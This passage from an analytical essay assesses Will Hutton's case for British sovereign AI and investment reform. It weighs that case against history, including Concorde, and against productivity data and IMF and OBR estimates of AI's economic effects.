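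Hutton has long wanted to reform the Treasury, and Connell and Reddy give him good evidence for doing so. Britain spends about £14bn a year supporting research and development in companies, over 80% of it through tax breaks that any qualifying firm can claim. Connell and Reddy trace this reliance on tax breaks to ministers' fear of being accused of "picking winners". The Treasury had only two or three economists monitoring the main tax breaks, and its officials told Connell in 2020 that they relied mainly on the Confederation of British Industry, a business lobby, for analysis. Connell and Reddy propose an independent office of about 30 people to judge what works. Hutton's larger ambitions would need more than that, because even an office that published good reports couldn't make the Treasury spend money.

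The supercomputer planned for Edinburgh shows how quickly the Treasury's priorities can change. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved the £800m project because the previous government had not set aside the money. In June 2025 it promised up to £750m for a supercomputer in the same city.

### Maker or taker?

In his January 2025 column on The Guardian's website, Hutton wrote that Britain should be a "maker" of AI and not only a "taker" of ideas from American companies. He welcomed the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, especially its proposal for a unit called UK Sovereign AI, which would work with private companies to give Britain a presence at the frontier of AI. Sovereign AI is AI capacity that a country owns or controls rather than merely buys from abroad. Hutton compared American dominance to imperial rule and called for "no AI without representation".

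A country that uses AI made elsewhere can still do well out of it. A British accountant works just as fast with an American model as with a British one. But ownership affects who receives the profits and whether someone else can switch the model off. The risk of being cut off has become more serious since Hutton wrote. Darling (2026) recounts in *Who owns the future?* that in 2026 the US government put export controls on the AI company Anthropic, which briefly withdrew its most capable models from users worldwide. Chatham House concludes in *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) that a strategy based only on closeness to the United States looks less and less sensible.

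This section describes the argument Hutton had made by January 2025, so his view of later events can only be inferred. The government launched a £500m Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 to invest in British start-ups. In July Darling's campaign group, The New Contract, published answers to freedom of information requests showing that over a third of the companies the fund had backed were American-owned. The government had attached no conditions to the investments, so it had no contractual way to stop the companies from moving abroad or selling themselves to a technology giant.

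This would presumably infuriate Hutton, since public money may be contributing to the process he describes. But a third of the companies may not account for a third of the money, and a company with an American parent can still do its research in Britain. Darling goes too far in calling the state "helpless", because ministers can block the takeover of an AI company on security grounds under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. They cannot use the act merely to keep a promising business British.

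The fund is also small compared with what the government buys. UKTN's *The UK’s AI future depends on more than compute* (2026) puts government contracts with large American technology companies at about £8bn. Darling cites the competition regulator's finding that restrictive software licences make British cloud customers overpay by at least £500m a year, as much as the whole fund. Changing what public bodies buy could do more for British suppliers than the fund can. Turobov's *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?* (2025) calls for compulsory targets for this that rise over time.

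Hutton may prefer Andy Burnham, who has since replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. Darling cites reports that Burnham's team was planning a "reset" of AI policy, with less courting of American companies and more support for British alternatives. But in *Who Owns the Learning?*, Labour's former deputy leader Tom Watson questions the assumption that sovereign AI means owning the chips, data centres and models.

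### Concorde and the case against national champions

Britain has tried to build world-leading technology before. In the 1950s and 1960s the state backed Concorde, the supersonic airliner developed with France, and the Advanced Gas-Cooled Reactor, a British design for nuclear power stations. An economist who had worked on aviation policy in government later estimated that the two lost about £33bn in 2023 prices. In *When Missions Fail*, Kelsey (2023) used government archives to investigate why.

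State engineers who believed in the projects dominated the advice to ministers, and other officials' doubts rarely reached the Cabinet. The aircraft industry had at first doubted that supersonic airliners would be profitable. Yet by the early 1970s more than 24,000 people in Britain were working on Concorde. Kelsey argues that long-term vision, which people usually praise in a government, made matters worse because it tied Britain to a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

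Good organisation would not have been enough either. The Atomic Energy Authority, which designed the reactor, had generous funding, independence and an inspiring goal, much like NASA. But it was competing with the United States, while NASA's rival was the Soviet Union. Kelsey sees the same mismatch in AI, where Britain attracted $4.4bn of private investment in 2022, compared with $47.4bn in the United States. He thinks competition policy and cooperation with America matter as much as building national champions.

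Kelsey builds on the historian David Edgerton, who rejects the idea that Britain declined because its rulers neglected science. Britain led Western Europe in science after the war. Edgerton argued in *The Shock of the Old* (2007) that countries that spend more on their own research don't reliably grow faster, because most of the technology any country uses comes from elsewhere. If this is right, being a taker of technology is normal for a medium-sized economy, and Britain should worry more about using AI well than about inventing it.

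Hutton does not answer Kelsey in these columns, but he would probably reply that he wants pension funds to back hundreds of private companies, not civil servants to design one aircraft. In a large portfolio, a few successes can pay for many failures. He could add that Kelsey credits the post-war state with improving roads, farming and the electricity supply. Hutton could also say that he, like Kelsey, wants Britain to work with allies in Europe and beyond.

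This is a good defence of the 2024 columns, but it works less well for January 2025, when Hutton called for "national AI champions" and approvingly quoted the action plan's comparison with Japan's industry ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s. Japan was then catching up in industries such as steel and cars, often with technology licensed from abroad, which is easier than overtaking the leader in a new field. Singapore's board is a stranger model for someone who cares so much about ownership, because it built up industry largely by attracting foreign multinationals.

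## Is AI raising British productivity, and is investment what holds it back?

Hutton assumes that Britain needs more investment, and more technology companies of its own, to gain much from AI. By late 2026 there was some evidence to test this assumption. British productivity was growing quite fast, and economists at the Bank of England, Cambridge and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had started to study whether AI was contributing.

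### Why the growth figures differ

In June 2026 Aubrey gave two figures for growth in output per hour between 2019 and early 2026, 3.5% using the Labour Force Survey and 5.5% using tax records. The ONS has since made the component approach its headline measure, and this puts growth over the same period at 7.3%.

The first two figures differ because they are based on different counts of workers. Fewer people now respond to the survey, while employers must report everyone on their payroll to the tax authority. *The boom in the denominator* (Du, 2026) reports that over the six quarters to early 2026 the survey showed 377,000 more employees and the tax records 133,000 fewer. Part of the survey's increase came from improvements to the survey. Since January 2024 the ONS has enlarged the sample, offered rewards for taking part and brought back face-to-face interviews, so it now finds workers it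 used to miss. Counting them looks like growth in jobs, which makes productivity look flat. *UK national productivity trends* (Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen, 2026) calculates that output per worker rose by 2.8% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 using tax records, but by only 0.3% using the survey.

Tax records don't include hours, though. The Productivity Lab's *Q2 2026* (2026) explains that the ONS multiplied the number of workers in the tax records by average hours from the survey, so even the better figure relied on the flawed survey. The component approach corrects the hours as well, but the ONS will not publish industry figures on this basis until March 2027. Until then, anyone looking for AI's effect on output per hour in particular industries has to use the old hours.

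Du also points out that productivity can rise without firms getting better. Output grew by 1.3% a year in the two years to mid-2026, more slowly than the 2.0% of 2016–19, and productivity improved mostly because hours had almost stopped growing. On the newer ONS figures, output grew by 2.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while hours fell by 0.5%. AI could be the reason, if firms are producing as much with fewer staff, but weak firms may also be closing. If a struggling restaurant shuts and its cooks move to a busier one, output per worker rises even though neither restaurant has improved. In 2024, 14% of firms closed and only 12.6% were new.

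### Where AI might be having an effect

In *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?*, an August 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Batten treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads to most industries and prompts further inventions, as steam power, electricity and computers did. In the American computer boom, productivity rose first in the industries that made the technology and later in those that used it most. Batten looks for the same order in Britain by comparing 2023–25 with 2010–19.

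The makers did contribute more to productivity growth in the later period. Computer programming and consultancy added 0.01 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour in the earlier period and 0.10 points in the later one. Information services, which include data centres, went from slightly reducing growth to adding 0.06 points.

The evidence on industries that use AI is weaker. Office administration started to help productivity, but finance, which uses a lot of AI, reduced it. Batten finds that industries where more firms use AI tended to improve their contribution to growth, but the share of firms using AI explains only about 10% of the differences between industries. If there were no real relationship, chance would still produce one this strong about 6.5% of the time. The link may also arise because successful industries have more money to spend on AI. Batten calls it tentative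 and doesn't claim that AI caused the improvement.

Aubrey finds that the information and communication sector gave the largest boost to output per hour between 2019 and 2025. Some of that boost comes from the ONS's price index for telecoms, which has fallen by 21% since 2019, so the same revenue now counts as more output. Aubrey gives more weight to data centres, such as the one Google opened in Hertfordshire in 2025. A data centre has a lot of expensive equipment and few staff, so it raises Britain's output per hour even if its customers are in Germany. This is a real gain from investment, as Hutton would expect, but it doesn't show that AI has made anyone else in Britain more productive.

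The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the government's official forecasts, has looked at output per worker using tax records. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) gives these yearly growth rates, among others:

| Industry | 2016–19 | 2022 to late 2024 | Late 2024 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 5.6% | 1.3% | 7.6% |
| Professional and scientific services | 1.1% | −0.8% | 3.7% |
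| Hotels and restaurants | 1.1% | −3.3% | 3.2% |
| Wholesale and retail | 1.2% | −2.0% | 2.4% |
| Finance and insurance | 2.5% | −3.9% | 0.3% |
| Administrative and support services | 1.2% | 2.7% | −1.3% |

The first two rows are consistent with AI helping. But hotels and restaurants sped up too, and AI is unlikely to have done much for them. Du notes that they were cutting jobs. The fall in administrative services also fits badly with Batten's result for office administration, although the periods and measures differ. AI has probably added a little to British productivity through software firms and data centres, perhaps one or two tenths of a percentage point a year on Batten's figures. A clear effect elsewhere in the economy would be hard to find yet.

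### How much could AI add?

The OBR expects AI to add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term, nearly a fifth of the 1.1% underlying growth it forecasts for 2031. It stresses that the size and timing of this effect are very uncertain. In September 2026, 30% of British businesses said they used some form of AI, twice as many as two years before.

An IMF staff paper, *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), is more optimistic. It treats each job as a bundle of tasks. A firm gives a task to AI when that costs less than paying a person to do it. As AI gets cheaper, firms hand over more tasks and buy more computing power and software to go with it.

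The result depends largely on the assumptions that AI makes each task it takes over 27% cheaper and that it spreads twice as fast as earlier automation did between 1980 and 2014. On these assumptions, total factor productivity is 1.4% higher after ten years and output is 8% higher. In the model, capital's share of income also rises by about ten percentage points in the long run, which is what Hutton fears.

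That is nearly 0.8% a year, about four times the OBR's figure. The two aren't directly comparable, because Bellon and colleagues assume that Britain has already fixed its planning system, energy costs and scale-up finance. They offer the numbers as an illustration, not a forecast. But the 27% comes from experiments published in 2023, and the AI that firms can buy now is far more capable. In other studies that Bellon and colleagues review, estimates of the gain in total factor productivity in rich countries range from less than 1% to 35% over a decade.

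The gap between 1.4% and 8% supports Hutton's argument about investment. It comes from capital deepening, so more than four-fifths of the extra output in this model depends on firms investing more. If British firms invest as little in AI as they have in other equipment, they will miss most of the gain. But this investment is spending by ordinary firms on using AI, and a firm in Leeds can invest heavily in AI made by foreign companies.

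### Money, skills or demand?

Hutton sees capital and ownership as the constraint, and Bellon and colleagues find many problems there. In 2024 British AI companies raised only 40% of their venture capital at home, while 80% of the money that British venture capital investors put into AI went abroad, mostly to American start-ups. British investors therefore have risk capital for AI but put most of it into foreign companies, which supports Hutton's pension rules better than a general shortage of money would.

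It is much less clear that this holds back productivity. The IMF model can't show whether it does, because it assumes the problem doesn't exist. In surveys, British businesses rank finance first or second among the obstacles to adopting digital technology, but a small manufacturer that can't afford new software has a different problem from an AI company that can't raise £20m. Bellon and colleagues compared AI use in 30 countries and found that skills mattered most, followed by computing infrastructure and openness to trade. They didn't include access to finance, so their results aren't evidence against Hutton either.

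A shortage of skills is the usual alternative explanation. British workers with AI skills earn about 14% more than others. In the IMF model, halving that premium by training or admitting more specialists adds 1.6 percentage points to output after ten years.

Li, a professor at Bayes Business School, thinks this gets things the wrong way round. In *The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, an article for the Academy of Social Sciences, Li calls skills a "derived demand", meaning that firms want skilled people only once they have a use for them. Training more people does little if firms think that using AI is too risky. Li blames unclear regulation and liability, a lack of trusted ways to check AI systems, and scattered data. A hospital that doesn't know who is responsible when AI misreads a scan may not use the technology, even if it can hire plenty of data scientists.

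This is partly right, but firms wouldn't pay extra for AI specialists if they didn't want them. Bellon and colleagues report that the premium for people who can use AI is much higher in Britain than in the United States, which suggests a shortage. Some firms probably can't find the people they need while others aren't looking. In the IMF model, Li's explanation matters about as much as skills. Halving the effect of regulatory uncertainty adds 1.7 percentage points to output after ten years.

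Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, argues in *AI Policy's Missing Half* (2026) that British policy favours the supply of AI over its adoption. Lawrence says that nearly everyone who advises ministers sells computing power, models or platforms, so ministers mostly hear about data centres and partnerships with large companies. Few people speak for the small businesses, councils and schools that would have to use AI. Lawrence's example is South Cambridgeshire District Council, where planning officers design and run their own AI tools with help from university researchers. Work like this combines existing models and often costs little.

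Lawrence gives no figures for how much time the planners save, and one council is not much evidence. British firms also don't seem unusually slow to try AI. In mid-2025, 34% of those with at least ten staff used it, compared with 36% in the United States and 37% in the European Union. But these surveys count a firm that uses AI once a month the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it, and Li and Lawrence are mainly worried about rebuilding. Rebuilding is also expensive, because a firm has to reorganise its data, retrain its staff and put up with some disruption before it sees a return.

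Hutton is right that investment matters, but a shortage of finance is only one possible reason for low investment. A manager who sees no safe or profitable use for AI won't borrow to buy it, however low the interest rate.

### Could Britain do well with other countries' AI?

Computers are the best precedent for AI. Bellon and colleagues review research showing that most of the productivity gains came from industries that used computers, such as retail and finance, rather than from those that made them. Britain benefited without owning Microsoft or Intel, and its total factor productivity grew almost as fast as America's in the years when firms were adopting computers. Hutton could point out that America still pulled ahead, and that the main difference between the two countries from 1995 to 2006 was capital deepening. This supports his argument about investment, but not his argument about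 ownership.

The economist Diane Coyle argues in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that growth depends on what people use a technology for, because economic value comes from meeting human needs. Few studies of AI examine what the extra productivity will be for. If two firms of solicitors use AI to send each other longer letters, for example, they produce more text per hour but nobody is better off.

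Coyle also expects AI to become a smaller part of the economy as it gets cheaper. In the middle of the nineteenth century, someone had to work for three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth century, it took less than half a second of work. Everyone depends on electricity, but generating it is now only about 2% of British GDP. If AI also becomes a small part of the economy, owning the companies that make it will matter less than Hutton thinks. The comparison has limits, because electricity left people with plenty of work that only they could do, and AI may not. The owners of AI could also make a lot of money before prices fall.

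Some of the gains would go abroad. Suppose a British insurer spends £100,000 a year on processing claims, and AI lets it do the same work for £73,000, including £20,000 for an American supplier. The £27,000 saving stays with the insurer, its staff or its customers. The £20,000 is an import, and any profit in it goes to the supplier's shareholders. Britain still gains if staff freed by the software find other useful work. Bellon and colleagues admit that their 8% may overstate the gain to Britain because firms will buy some AI services from abroad.

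Hutton's stronger argument is that foreign AI could become expensive or unavailable. Bellon and colleagues estimate that if adopting foreign AI cost 25% more, the gain in output after five years would be 0.5% instead of 3.3%, a loss of about £82bn a year. A British alternative that was 90% as good would recover roughly half of that loss.

These losses look too large. In the model, the cost of adopting AI falls in a straight line by 80% over 17 years, so after five years it is only about 24% lower, and a 25% markup brings it almost back to its starting level. Much of the £82bn therefore comes from a delay of about four years. The model also applies the markup to the whole cost of adoption, including the work of fitting AI into the business. If an American company charged 25% more for its AI model, only part of that cost would rise.

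Bellon and colleagues want Britain to invest in computing power, electricity and access to data, so that it could expand quickly if it had to. British firms could then run open models, which anyone can download and no foreign government can switch off. Bellon and colleagues advise against trying to copy the most advanced models, and they don't estimate what a British alternative would cost to build.
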